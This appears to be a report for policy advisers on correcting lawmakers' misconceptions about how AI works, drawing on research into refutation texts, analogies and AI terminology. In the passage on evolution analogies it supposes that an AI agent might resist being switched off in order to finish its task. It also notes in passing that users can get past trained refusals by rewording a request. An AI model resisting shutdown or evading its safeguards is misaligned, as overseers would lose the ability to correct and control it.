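The psychologist Stella Vosniadou holds that even young children have fairly coherent theories, which rest on a larger framework of assumptions. When a lesson conflicts with the framework, children often combine the two into a **synthetic model**. Children who learn that the earth is round but still assume that the ground must be flat may picture people living on a floor inside a hollow ball. Similarly, an official who learns about training but still assumes that all software follows written rules may conclude that an AI system reads its training data and writes itself a rulebook, and might then order the company to hand the rulebook over. On this theory, a correction has to address the assumption about software as well as the belief about the AI system.

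Andrea diSessa, who co-wrote *Misconceptions Reconceived*, thinks that much everyday knowledge consists of small intuitions, such as "more effort gives a bigger result", and that people use whichever one a situation brings to mind. The belief that a chatbot is programmed might then consist of intuitions such as "machines do what someone set them to do" and "every fault has a cause". When a chatbot gives a wrong deadline, an official could say that it was programmed, and when it writes a good poem, the same official could say that it has a mind of its own. Some of these intuitions are worth keeping. The wrong deadline does have a cause, and an adviser can suggest looking for it in the training data and the rewards.

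The two theories predict different answers to a concept inventory. If officials have a coherent theory of machine learning, they should choose the "programmed" answer to nearly every question. If their knowledge is in pieces, their choices should change with each question's wording and example.

Michelene Chi attributes some of the most stubborn errors to putting a process in the wrong category. People mistake an emergent process, in which many small interactions add up to a pattern, for a directed one, in which someone or something brings about the result. A drop of ink spreads through a glass of water because its molecules move at random, but the ink can seem to seek out the clear water. Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues give evolution as another example, because students look for a direct cause of what is a gradual change in a population.

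Chi's theory would explain why people swing between "someone programmed it" and "it decided to teach itself", since both beliefs assume that a person or the AI itself controlled the result. But training is only partly like ink spreading through water with nobody directing it, because developers choose the data and the objective. A briefing that called AI behaviour "emergent" without explaining this could stop an official from looking for a handwritten rule, but also suggest that the company had no influence over the result.

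### Old beliefs can survive the lesson

Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, tested whether people lose their old beliefs when they learn better ones. They had 65 undergraduates judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as possible. The everyday and scientific views agree on half of the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", and disagree on the other half, such as "The sun revolves around the Earth".

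Students made more mistakes on the second half in all ten subjects, by 8 to 29 percentage points. They also took about 0.4 seconds longer on average, and in most subjects they were slower even when they answered correctly. Shtulman and Valcarcel conclude that learning suppresses old theories without removing them. Some of the answers they scored as correct are disputable. For instance, they count "Fire is composed of matter" as false, but flames contain hot gas and soot, so a careful student might hesitate. A few such items are unlikely to explain a difference that appeared in every subject.

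In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, Shtulman and Young (2024) gave 138 undergraduates a tutorial that explained the science of life and matter and refuted common misconceptions. Afterwards, the students judged counterintuitive statements more accurately but no faster. Shtulman and Young also describe an earlier study in which even professional biologists took longer to recognise that a plant is a living thing than that an animal is, and made more mistakes about plants.

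These experiments covered school science, not AI. If beliefs about software behave the same way, an official who understands how models are trained may still ask "Who wrote this rule?" when a journalist calls about a scandal. A written list of what to request from a company would help, because the official could consult it without having to suppress the old belief under pressure.

### Trials of refutation texts

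A **refutation text** states a misconception, says it is wrong and explains the correct account. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) gives an example that states the common belief that the peregrine falcon is on the US list of endangered and threatened species, says this is not true, and explains that the last listed subspecies came off the list in 1999.

Researchers usually measure the benefit of such a text with a number called Hedges' *g*. Apart from a small correction for small samples,

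*g* = (average score of the refutation group − average score of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a *g* of 0.41 means that readers of the refutation score about 4 points higher on average. With scores that follow a bell curve, the average reader of the refutation would do better than about 66% of the comparison group. With no benefit, the figure would be 50%.

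Schroeder and Kucera, and later Danielson and colleagues, combined the results of many trials of refutation texts. *Effectiveness of conceptual change strategies in science education* (2024) did the same for three broader teaching strategies. Cognitive conflict means showing students something their belief can't explain. Cognitive bridging means building on ideas they already have, and category shift means teaching them what kind of process they are learning about, as Chi recommends.

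| Analysis | Method | Size | Average *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and Kucera | Refutation text | 44 comparisons, 3,869 people | 0.41 |
| Danielson and colleagues | Refutation text | 76 studies, 10,265 people | 0.37 |
| *Effectiveness of conceptual change strategies* | All strategies | 218 studies, 18,051 students | 1.10 |
| | Cognitive conflict | 150 studies | 1.10 |
| | Cognitive bridging | 30 studies | 1.06 |
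| | Category shift | 9 studies | 0.88 |

The differences among the three strategies are too small, and the studies of category shift too few, to show which theory is right.

The gap between about 0.4 and 1.1 has several likely causes. In most trials of refutation texts, both groups read a short text with the same correct information, and Danielson and colleagues excluded studies with interactive teaching. The broader strategies can fill whole lessons with experiments, simulations or discussion, which should achieve more than two extra sentences in a text. Researchers also often compare these strategies with ordinary teaching.

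Some of the gap may also come from weaker research. Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues found large average effects in biology teaching, with refutation texts the most effective single method. But the size of the effects depended strongly on the number of participants and on **publication bias**, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones. Many studies also measured only whether students had learned new facts, which they can do while keeping the old model. The most successful teaching dealt with simpler subjects, such as the heart and blood vessels. *Effectiveness of conceptual change strategies* reports that the average effect fell from 1.10 to 0.93 after a statistical adjustment for publication bias.

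Publication bias may have inflated the figures for refutation texts too. Schroeder and Kucera found an average *g* of 0.45 in journal articles but only 0.11 in six comparisons from dissertations, not clearly different from zero. When they used a standard method to fill in results that seemed to be missing, the overall figure fell from 0.41 to 0.28. Danielson and colleagues searched harder for unpublished work and found less sign of bias. In their analysis of scores after reading, unpublished studies averaged 0.31 and published ones 0.39, a difference that could be due to chance. An adviser planning a briefing would be safer expecting a benefit of about 0.3.

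Effects also varied widely around the average. Danielson and colleagues calculated a **prediction interval**, the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably fall, of −0.53 to 1.26. A new refutation text could work very well, or it could do worse than a plain one. For the broader strategies, the interval was 0.19 to 2.38, so the benefit could be anything from small to very large. None of the 26 study features they examined, including the topic, the length of the text and the age of the readers, reliably explained the variation. Effects were about as large for controversial topics, such as vaccination and climate change, as for uncontroversial ones.

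Since nobody can yet predict which refutations will fail, an adviser should try a text on a few people before sending it to a whole committee. Testing them only with a true/false quiz could miss a real improvement. In *Investigating epistemic emotions experienced while reading refutation texts*, readers of refutations explained the correct account better than readers of plain text, but did no better on true/false questions. It would be better to ask officials what an inspector would find in a chatbot's source code, and why.

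Refutation texts seem to change beliefs more than attitudes. In the seven studies that measured attitudes, Danielson and colleagues found an average effect of 0.08, which was not clearly different from zero. An official who learns how chatbots work may therefore keep supporting the same bill, which is not a failure if the aim was to give the official an accurate mental model.

### Backfire

Some advisers avoid mentioning a misconception for fear of strengthening it. Psychologists once took this **backfire effect** seriously and suggested three ways it might happen. A correction might contain so many counterarguments that readers give up on it, it might make the false claim more familiar, or it might threaten something central to the reader's identity.

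The fear that correcting a misconception will backfire and strengthen it now looks exaggerated. Danielson and colleagues cite evidence that backfire effects are rare and small, and their own analysis found no sign of widespread backfire. It could have missed some cases, because the average can improve even when a few readers become more convinced of the misconception. A negative *g* doesn't prove backfire, since readers of the refutation may still have improved, but less than readers of the plain text. Politicians may have more reason than students to defend a position they have taken in public. Still, the risk of backfire is a poor reason to leave the misconception out of a briefing.

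### How long corrections last

Forgetting is a bigger problem than backfire. In Mason and Geller's *Overcoming Science Misconceptions* (2025), 95 undergraduates judged six false statements about science. Each student then read refutation texts about three of them and plain texts about the other three. The two kinds of text were nearly identical, except that only the refutation texts stated the misconception and denied it.

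| | Before reading | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements accepted, refutation text | 61% | 21% | 29% |
| False statements accepted, plain text | 66% | 40% | 45% |

The refutations kept most of their advantage for two weeks, although some errors returned. Students who found a text surprising were more likely to give up the misconception. Mason and Geller note that other studies have had mixed results, and that in some, people went back to their original beliefs.

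Schroeder and Kucera found an average *g* of 0.43 on tests taken between eight days and a month after reading, about the same as on the first day. The figure for longer delays was 0.56, but it came from only two comparisons. Readers of refutations thus stayed ahead of the comparison groups, though both groups may have forgotten material at a similar rate.

Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, tried conversation instead. They recruited 375 adults who believed at least one myth about psychology, such as that people use only 10% of their brains. Each person rated how true the myth was from 0 to 100 and explained why they believed it. One group then had a three-round conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old Anthropic model, which had seen their reasons and argued against the myth. A second group read a passage in the style of a textbook, and a third chatted with the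 AI about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. These are the average ratings of people who completed every stage:

| | Before | Straight after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation about the myth | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Unrelated chat | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

The conversation did best at first, but after two months its lead over the passage was small enough to be due to chance. Corbett and Tangen call the passage a refutation, but they designed it to address the myth "indirectly", so it may have been closer to a plain text. So the experiment doesn't show that a conversation works better than a good refutation text.

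Belief also fell by 14 points in the third group, which received no correction. Corbett and Tangen had selected each person's strongest belief, and unusually high ratings tend to be lower when measured again. Without this group, they might have attributed a lasting fall of 34 points to the conversation, when about 20 is a better estimate.

None of the three treatments reduced belief in myths it had not covered more than the others did. If the same holds for AI, an official who stops believing that programmers write a chatbot's answers may still think that it remembers everything users type, and will need a separate correction for that. A parliament that wanted to use chatbots to make these corrections would also have to consider that it was relying on one company's product for explanations of an industry it was about to regulate.

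### Training a small model in class

*Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026) describes a first-year computing course at a Finnish university in which students trained a small language model themselves. The software runs in a web browser on an ordinary laptop. Students choose a collection of texts to train the model on, such as children's stories or Shakespeare. The model produces random characters at first, but within minutes it begins to produce readable text.

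Before and after this homework, 162 students explained in their own words why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. They mentioned misconceptions 37 times before the homework and 10 times after it. Examples included the beliefs that the model had searched the web badly or mistranslated an English answer into Finnish. The share of students who mentioned training data rose from 13% to 38%.

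This is encouraging for a single piece of homework, but Pope and Tedre describe no comparison group or later test. Students may have mentioned training data because they had just spent time choosing it. Some of the misconceptions are also partly true of certain products. For example, a chatbot with web search can give a wrong answer because it searched badly. Pope and Tedre also did not count how many students believed that programmers write a model's answers.

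An adviser could test that belief directly with the same software by training the model twice in front of officials, first on children's stories and then on Shakespeare, without changing the code. Officials who expected the model's style to be in the code would see the same program produce two different styles. This would meet Posner and colleagues' first condition, because the old belief can't explain the result. It might also produce the surprise that accompanied successful correction in Mason and Geller's experiment. Nobody appears to have tried this demonstration on legislators.

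### A refutation of the "programmed" belief

An adviser with no time for a demonstration could put a short refutation in a briefing note:

Programmers write code that trains a chatbot on a huge amount of text. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, and most of what the chatbot can say comes from them. Staff also write some parts of the product by hand, such as its standing instructions and filters, but most answers have no written rule behind them. Many people mistakenly think that programmers write rules for the answers, so they expect an inspector to be able to find the cause of a wrong answer by looking up the faulty rule.

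A version that only states the facts would leave out the first three sentences:

> Programmers write code that trains a chatbot on a huge amount of text. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, which produce most of what the chatbot can say. Staff also write some parts of the product by hand, such as its standing instructions and filters.

Everything in the second version is true, but an official can fit all of it into the old belief. "Programmers write code" seems to confirm that belief. "Weights" may sound like the points that a pretrial risk tool gives for each previous arrest, which somebody chose and an inspector can read. The official could learn a new word from the paragraph and still expect to find the faulty rule.

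Schroeder and Kucera explain why it helps to state a misconception and deny it. In their theory, old information stays in memory, and reading about a misconception brings it to mind. If the correct account follows at once, the reader has both in mind together and can notice that they conflict. With practice, the correct account comes to mind first. This fits Shtulman and Valcarcel's finding that old beliefs survive, because the correct account only has to come to mind before the old belief, not erase it.

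The refutation is longer, so its readers spend more time on the subject, but that may not fully explain why they learn more. Schroeder and Kucera found an average benefit of 0.45 even where the two texts differed in length by less than 10%.

No study has compared these two paragraphs. If they had the same effect as Mason and Geller's texts, about 29% of readers would hold the misconception two weeks after reading the first version, compared with 45% after the second. The refutation could also lead readers who stop blaming a programmer to conclude that nobody is responsible. Adding a sentence saying that the company chose the training data, tested the chatbot and released it could prevent this.

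### From students to legislators

Thirty of Schroeder and Kucera's 44 comparisons involved university-level students, and those 30 had an average *g* of 0.33. Danielson and colleagues looked only for studies of students, and few of their samples included other adults. None of the trials described here involved legislators.

The basic advantage of a refutation probably holds for legislators too, because they read and remember much as other people do. Corbett and Tangen's participants were aged 19 to 78, about half had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, and their beliefs changed considerably. Like the errors in these trials, the "programmed" belief concerns how something works, and there is a clear correct answer.

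The size of the benefit is harder to generalize to policymakers. Students in an experiment have to read the text, whereas a legislator may skim a briefing or leave it to an assistant. Danielson and colleagues also note that researchers expect people with more background knowledge to have fewer misconceptions, but to be more committed to the ones they have. A legislator who once ran a payroll software company might therefore be harder to persuade than one who had never thought about programming.

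Two studies of working professionals come a little closer to the situation of legislators. Danielson and colleagues describe one in which teachers, speech pathologists and other staff read refutations of a myth about autism. The refutations worked at first, but the effect faded, even among people who knew a lot about autism. Corbett and Tangen describe another, in which teachers changed their beliefs more after reading refutations tailored to their earlier answers than after reading general ones. An adviser could copy this by asking an official why a chatbot might give a wrong deadline, then writing a correction that addresses the official's answer.

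Legislators also have to remember a correction for longer than most of these students did. A committee may vote on a bill six months after its briefing, and by then some members could be looking for the faulty rule again. The adviser could repeat the correction in the voting papers, next to the clause about inspecting source code.

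## When an analogy corrects an error and when it adds one

An adviser with two minutes to explain where a chatbot's behaviour comes from may not have time to refute a mistaken belief carefully, and may instead say that "AI is grown, not built". Analogies like this are quick and easy to repeat, and they can make a strange process easier to understand. But a legislator who accepts one may also draw conclusions from it that the adviser didn't intend.

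### How people reason from an analogy

Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, explained how people get from a familiar case to a new one. Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system first matches the parts, the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons. They then carry over the relations between the parts and drop the qualities of each part:

revolves around (planet, sun) → revolves around (electron, nucleus)

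yellow (sun) → dropped

Listeners don't carry over every relation, either. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but people tend to carry over only the difference in mass. Mass, attraction and orbits form a connected system of causes that doesn't include heat. Gentner calls this preference for connected relations **systematicity**. It lets one short sentence convey a chain of causes and effects.

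Some of the relations an analogy carries over may be false in the new case. Physicists gave up the solar-system picture of the atom about a century ago because electrons don't follow orbits as planets do. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, stresses that conclusions reached by analogy may be wrong, so people have to check them against what they know about the new case. But a legislator who needs an analogy because they know little about AI has little to check those conclusions against.

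### Electricity as water and as a crowd

Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, tested whether analogies change people's conclusions or only their vocabulary. They gave students problems about simple electric circuits, each with a second battery or resistor (a part that limits the current) added either in line with the first or side by side with it.

Students who think of current as flowing water can treat a battery as a tank. Stacking one tank on another doubles the height of the water and so its pressure, while putting two tanks side by side leaves the height unchanged. Batteries behave the same way. But these students tend to see a resistor as an obstacle and conclude that two obstacles must always reduce the flow more than one. Students who think of current as a moving crowd can treat a resistor as a gate. Two gates side by side let through twice as many people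 as one, and two resistors side by side also let through more current than one. But nothing in a crowd behaves much like a battery.

In their first experiment, Gentner and Gentner analysed the 15 of 36 students who consistently pictured electricity as either water or a crowd. As predicted, those who pictured water did better on questions about batteries, and those who pictured a crowd did better on questions about resistors. The students had chosen their own pictures, so the two groups might have differed in other ways. In the second experiment, the researchers taught 18 students either a water picture or a crowd picture, in which mice ran through gates. Students taught the crowd picture said in 93% of their answers that two resistors side by side would let through at least as much current as one, compared with 63% for students taught the water picture. When only "more current" counted as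 correct, the gap could have been due to chance.

The prediction about batteries failed in the second experiment. Students who had learned to think of batteries as tanks did no better on batteries than the other students. They couldn't carry the relation over to batteries because they had never understood it in tanks. When Gentner and Gentner asked them about the tanks themselves, only about 35% of their answers were right.

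The same could happen when an adviser compares training to evolution. Many students think that something directs evolution, and a legislator who thinks so too might conclude that a model tries to improve itself. The legislator would then be back to believing that the model decided to teach itself.

### Bridging analogies

Some people understand the familiar case but don't accept that the new one is like it. Physics students often deny that a table pushes up on a book lying on it. A teacher can have them press down on a spring and feel it push back, but they may object that a table is nothing like a spring. *Facilitating conceptual change using analogies* describes a way around this objection, which is to move from a hand on a spring to a book on a flexible table, then to a book on a solid table. The student can see the flexible table bend, and can then think of the solid one as bending too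 little to notice.

Stephens and Clement call the starting point an **anchoring case**, a situation in which students' existing knowledge gives the right answer. Clement (1993), in *Using Bridging Analogies and Anchoring Intuitions to Deal with Students' Preconceptions*, tried lessons built on such sequences in three areas of mechanics and found that students who took them improved much more than a comparison group. The lessons also included class discussion, so the analogies may not account for all of the difference.

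An analogy can also help where contrary evidence has failed. TIE, a publication for international schools, recounts a 1989 study by Dupin and Johsua of students who thought a light bulb uses up electric current. A demonstration showed them the current was the same on both sides of the bulb, but many kept their belief. Comparing the current to a train on a circular track worked better. The demonstration gave students a reason to be dissatisfied with their old idea, and the train gave them a replacement they could understand, since as many carriages leave any point on the track as arrive there.

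An adviser could build a similar sequence for AI. It might begin with the letter filter, whose weights an official can read, then move to the small language model that the Finnish students trained, and end with a commercial chatbot. At each step, the official would see that examples shape the system's behaviour and that nobody writes it out. Because the letter filter is itself a trained model, it has more in common with a chatbot than a plant or a dog does. The adviser would still have to explain that nobody can read a chatbot's weights the way the official can read the filter's.

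### What a single analogy leaves out

Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988), in *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, studied what happens to analogies when students go on to more advanced work. Teachers often compare blood vessels to household plumbing, which helps medical students see that a narrower vessel resists flow more. But blood vessels also stretch, and the heart pumps in beats, and both affect flow in ways that have no counterpart in a water pipe.

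The students knew that blood vessels are flexible, and most had been taught a complete account, but they often ignored the effects of stretching or assumed that it mattered only because it changed the vessel's width. Spiro and colleagues call this the "reductive force" of analogy, meaning that a complex idea shrinks to the part that the analogy covers. They report that it happens even when teachers and textbooks stress that the analogy is inadequate. They noticed these errors while studying other questions and don't say how many students made each one, so their paper doesn't show how common the errors are.

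Gray and Holyoak (2021) are more optimistic. They discuss a lesson that compares a living cell to a restaurant kitchen, and think the comparison is valuable if the teacher recognises its shortcomings, such as the fact that kitchens don't reproduce by splitting in two. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Spiro and colleagues also recommend analogies for beginners. They worry about people who have to learn more than the basics, such as a legislator drafting a clause on inspections. Someone who wants to follow the news about AI may never need to.

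### Five images of AI

Leticia García Martínez has briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians for the campaign group ControlAI. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recommends "AI is grown, not built" as a memorable line. The other four images below appear in LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas. The last column gives a conclusion that a legislator could draw from each image, though nobody has counted how many do.

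| Image | What carries over | What doesn't | False inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Grown, not built" | Developers set the conditions, and most of the behaviour comes out of training | A plant grows from its own seed and keeps growing. Developers choose the data and the objective, and the weights stay fixed after training | The company had no influence over the behaviour, so it isn't responsible |
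| A "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance) | Fluent text is weak evidence that the speaker knows what it means or that it is true | A parrot repeats phrases it has heard. A model can solve problems whose answers were not in its training data | AI can't help anyone design a new weapon, so nobody needs to test for that |
| A blurry compressed picture of the web | The weights keep the broad patterns of the training text but lose detail, and the model fills the gaps with plausible guesses | A compressed picture is a copy of one original. Most answers combine patterns from many texts | Every answer is a poor copy of a web page, whose author the company could identify and pay |
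| A trained animal | Rewards strengthen whatever earned them, including tricks the trainer didn't intend | A dog keeps learning from its owner. Conversations leave a model's weights unchanged | Staff can cure a chatbot of a bad habit by telling it off |
| Evolution by selection | Many small changes that improve a score can add up to abilities nobody designed | Mutations are random, but training calculates which way to adjust each weight. Developers also choose the score | AI must have a survival instinct, as animals do |

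A faulty inference can have a true conclusion. For example, an agent might resist being switched off because that would prevent it from finishing its task. But the comparison with evolution is no evidence that it would resist, and a legislator who wants to know whether it would should ask for tests.

García Martínez wants lines that parliamentarians can repeat in their own words to colleagues and constituents. "Grown, not built" is suitable, and it briefly refutes the "programmed" belief. García Martínez follows it with an explanation of how AI differs from ordinary software, but a parliamentarian who repeats the slogan will probably leave the explanation out. A slightly longer version, "AI is grown, not built, and the company is the grower", would be harder to misread, because growers choose the seed and the soil and are responsible for what they sell.

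LawAI describes lawsuits in which artists accused the makers of image generators of copyright infringement, calling the systems "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of the training pictures. Critics of this analogy instead compared training to an art inspector taking every possible measurement of a picture, which would suggest that training copies nothing. Each analogy favours the side that uses it, but neither shows how often a particular system reproduces pictures from its training data, which experts could test.

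### Images that people already have

Listeners usually have their own analogy before an adviser offers one. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected 11,790 metaphors for AI from American adults between May 2023 and August 2024. The most common were a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). Only 2% of participants chose an animal, and neither parrots nor compressed pictures were common enough to form a separate group. Over the study period, people became less likely to compare AI to a search engine or a computer and more likely to compare it to an assistant, a teacher or a friend.

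People may choose analogies largely by appearance. Gentner describes an experiment in which people had to argue a point using films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the case resembled a film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when only the underlying relations matched. A chatbot looks like a search box and writes like a person, so those comparisons come to mind easily, although neither explains much about training.

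Cheng and colleagues told participants that accuracy didn't matter, so their answers don't show how people would reason about a bill. Still, an adviser could begin by asking a legislator what AI is like. A legislator who says "a search engine" may think every wrong answer comes from a faulty web page, and needs a different correction from one who says "a brain".

### Analogies in technology law

Maas's review sorts 55 analogies by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what effects it has. Different analogies point to different laws. People who call AI a product will think of product safety rules, while people who call it a weapon will think of the laws of war.

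LawAI describes several analogies that seem to have influenced policy. The US military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. This description expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. In the mid-2000s, American courts hearing complaints about censorship by search engines compared search results to newspaper editorials.

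Courts now face a similar choice with chatbots. Section 230, part of a 1996 American law, protects online services from liability for what their users post. If a court compares a chatbot to a search engine, the chatbot's developer may get some of this protection. If the court decides the chatbot creates new content, the developer may be liable for its false statements. A judge who thinks chatbots only look up stored answers could therefore apply the wrong law.

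In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, Boine traces another analogy, between AI competition and the Cold War. After Google's AlphaGo program beat leading players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017, the investor Kai-Fu Lee called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that spurred the American space programme. An American government commission later conceded that the rivalry between America and China over AI was not like the space race, much as the medical students knew that blood vessels stretch. Even so, Boine finds the Cold War parallel throughout the commission's report.

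The cases lawmakers remember can limit a law in the same way. Boine argues that the drafters of the European Union's AI Act were first thinking of scandals about biased software for hiring and detecting fraud. They later added rules for general-purpose models, the strictest of which target models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companion chatbots, which can harm teenagers by simulating friendship, may escape the strictest rules in both sets because they make no hiring decisions and often use smaller models.

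None of these histories proves that an analogy caused a law. The US military had other reasons to defend its networks, and the American commission worried about the country's dependence on computer chips from Taiwan. LawAI itself says that the influence of metaphors is not absolute.

Maas also argues that a metaphor can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. This is reasonable when the question is which law to apply. But an analogy about how a model works can lead people to predict something false, such as that scolding a chatbot will change its weights.

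### Drugs, aircraft, bridges and nuclear power

Some analogies compare institutions rather than mechanisms. A person can propose an aviation-style regulator for AI without believing that a language model works like an aeroplane. García Martínez sets out the argument that ControlAI uses with parliamentarians in three steps, which amount to this:

1. AI is like other high-risk industries.
2. Those industries have to meet strict safety standards, which include showing that a product is safe before the public uses it.
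3. So AI should have to meet such standards too.

The first premise is true of only some AI systems. Boine points out that the label "AI" covers both spam filters and systems that their makers hope will match human intelligence. A spam filter doesn't need to be certified the way an airliner does, but the case for certification is stronger for agents that can break into outside computers. A bill based on this argument should therefore name the systems it covers and the harms it is meant to prevent.

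The second premise fits García Martínez's examples. Engineers have to show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, drug companies have to test a new medicine in several phases, and regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. But not every risky industry works this way. In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars, and dietary supplements go on sale without the approval that drugs need.

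"Showing that it is safe" also means different things in different industries. An engineer can calculate a bridge's strength from the properties of steel, but nobody can do anything similar for a large language model. Drugs are a closer comparison, because a company may not fully understand why a drug works but can still test it by comparing patients who are given it with patients who aren't. Approval still doesn't prove that the drug is harmless, since regulators accept some side effects in return for the benefits. A law should therefore specify which kind of evidence it requires.

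Even if both premises are true, the conclusion needs more support. Governments require tests before sale because a product can do serious harm, buyers can't judge the danger themselves, and tests can reveal it in time. The first two reasons apply to some AI systems. The third applies only in part, since tests can miss a dangerous ability. Opponents of regulation could argue that this makes testing pointless, and supporters could reply that regulators need better tests and should also limit what a system can do while doubts remain.

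The details of each comparison can mislead people drafting a law. A model's weights and tools may change after approval, while a pill's ingredients stay the same. An aircraft certificate covers a machine with a known purpose, but people use one language model for thousands of purposes. LawAI warns that treating AI as a product can miss risks during development. The Claude break-ins are an example, because they happened in the company's own security tests. Drug law has a useful precedent, since companies need permission before testing a new drug on people.

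Inspectors can visit a nuclear plant and account for its fuel, but they can't account for every copy of a model whose weights anyone can download. The chips used for training are more like nuclear fuel, because they are physical objects and, according to Boine, a single company in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones. Nuclear-style inspections might therefore work for large training runs but fail for models that are already public.

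García Martínez warns that a meeting can drift into discussing the example. An adviser can avoid this by stating only the part of the comparison that matters, as in "like a drug, it should go through independent trials before release".

### Choosing a second analogy

Spiro and colleagues suggest two remedies for the errors that an analogy causes. The adviser should say where it fails, and should add another analogy that is right where the first is wrong. The compressed picture and the trained dog make a good pair:

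A chatbot is a bit like a blurry, compressed picture of the text it learned from. Details are missing, and it fills the gaps with guesses. It is also a bit like a dog trained with treats, because it tends to do whatever earned a reward, which may not be what the trainer wanted. But a dog keeps learning at home, whereas a chatbot's weights stay the same when you talk to it, just as a picture stays the same when you look at it.

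The picture analogy corrects the idea that staff can retrain a chatbot by telling it off, and the dog analogy corrects the idea that a chatbot only copies, since a dog can pick up tricks that nobody showed it. Pairing the picture with a parrot would work less well because both suggest copying, and a legislator who heard the two together might become more confident that chatbots only copy.

The blurry picture and the dog could also both lead a legislator to underrate AI, since neither can solve a research problem in physics. The adviser should say plainly what AI can do and cite a recent test result, instead of looking for a third analogy. Spiro and colleagues acknowledge that several analogies are harder to keep in mind than one, and recommend simpler methods for simple material. An official who only needs to know that a ministry's chatbot stores conversations for two years doesn't need an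 analogy.

Nobody appears to have tested this pair of analogies on legislators. An adviser can roughly check an official's understanding by asking a question that one of the analogies would lead them to answer wrongly, such as "If your staff tell the chatbot off on Monday, will it behave better on Tuesday?" An official who says yes, without mentioning stored comments or further training, is probably still relying on the dog analogy.

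## What the words for AI lead people to infer

When engineers say "the model learns", they are using a verb borrowed from descriptions of people and animals and given a narrower meaning. Few people object to the phrase, whereas an adviser who says that a chatbot is like a dog is openly making a comparison that listeners can challenge. Listeners who don't know the narrower meaning of "learns" will assume the ordinary one, along with everyday ideas about how learning works.

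AI researchers have known about this problem for half a century. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who warned in 1976 that a researcher who uses "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" as a label for part of a program "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott suggested labelling the part "G0034" instead, and then trying to convince someone that it understood anything. Ibrahim and Cheng, in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms have become more common in work on language models.

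### Five words and their replacements

To the public, "agent" suggests someone who acts on intentions and can be at fault. If a critic challenges the word, a company can say it meant only the technical sense, roughly a program that runs a model in a loop with tools. The company benefits from the public meaning but has to defend only the technical one. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) call this **glosslighting** in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, and they think it can happen without anyone meaning to mislead.

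The everyday inferences in this table are plausible ones, and nobody has counted how many legislators draw them.

| Word | Technical meaning | Everyday inference | Replacement | Cost of the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Learns" | Training adjusts the weights to improve a score | It gets better with every conversation | "Its developer trained it on data" | Leaves out what a product picks up from saved notes or from examples in the conversation |
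| "Hallucinates" | Presents false or unsupported content as fact | It normally sees the truth but sometimes has an episode | "States things that are false or have no source" | Longer, and still mixes several causes |
| "Decides" | Computes an output that selects an option | It weighed the case and is answerable for the result | "The agency refused the claim because of the model's score" | Longer, and a poor fit for an agent that selects its own next step |
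| "Guardrails" | Trained refusals, filters and limits on access | A barrier that holds whatever the user does | "Training and filters that block some harmful requests" | Longer, and "some" needs a figure |
| "Kill switch" | A way to stop a system that its operator controls | One button stops every copy at once | "A tested procedure for shutting down the copies the company runs" | Much longer, and hard to fit in a headline |

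"Hallucinates" is misleading because a language model produces true and false sentences by the same process. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, adds that the word covers different problems, including missing source material, unclear prompts and manipulated training data. Each needs a different remedy. "Makes things up" is shorter than the replacement in the table but suggests that the model means to deceive. A court rule can refer more exactly to "citations of cases that do not exist", but it will then cover only that kind of error.

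"Guardrails" and "kill switch" come from roads and machinery, so they would remain in a bill even if every human-like word were removed. These terms may lead people to trust the safeguards they describe too much. A steel guardrail stops a car no matter who is driving, but a user can sometimes get past a trained refusal by rewording the request. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which many people called a kill switch. The requirement applied only to copies under the developer's control, but someone who knew it only by its nickname might have expected it to also stop copies that other people had already downloaded.

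### Experiments on wording

Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested whether a system's name affects what people think of it. They asked 397 adults, most of them British, to rate one of ten things, such as "an algorithm", "a computer program" or "artificial intelligence", with no further description. The name accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the thing seemed, 18% in how capable and 14% in how controllable. Participants rated artificial intelligence as less controllable than a computer program.

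Some of these differences are reasonable, since a robot is easier to touch than an algorithm. The name did not significantly affect whether people thought the system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, such as diagnosing illness or predicting the weather.

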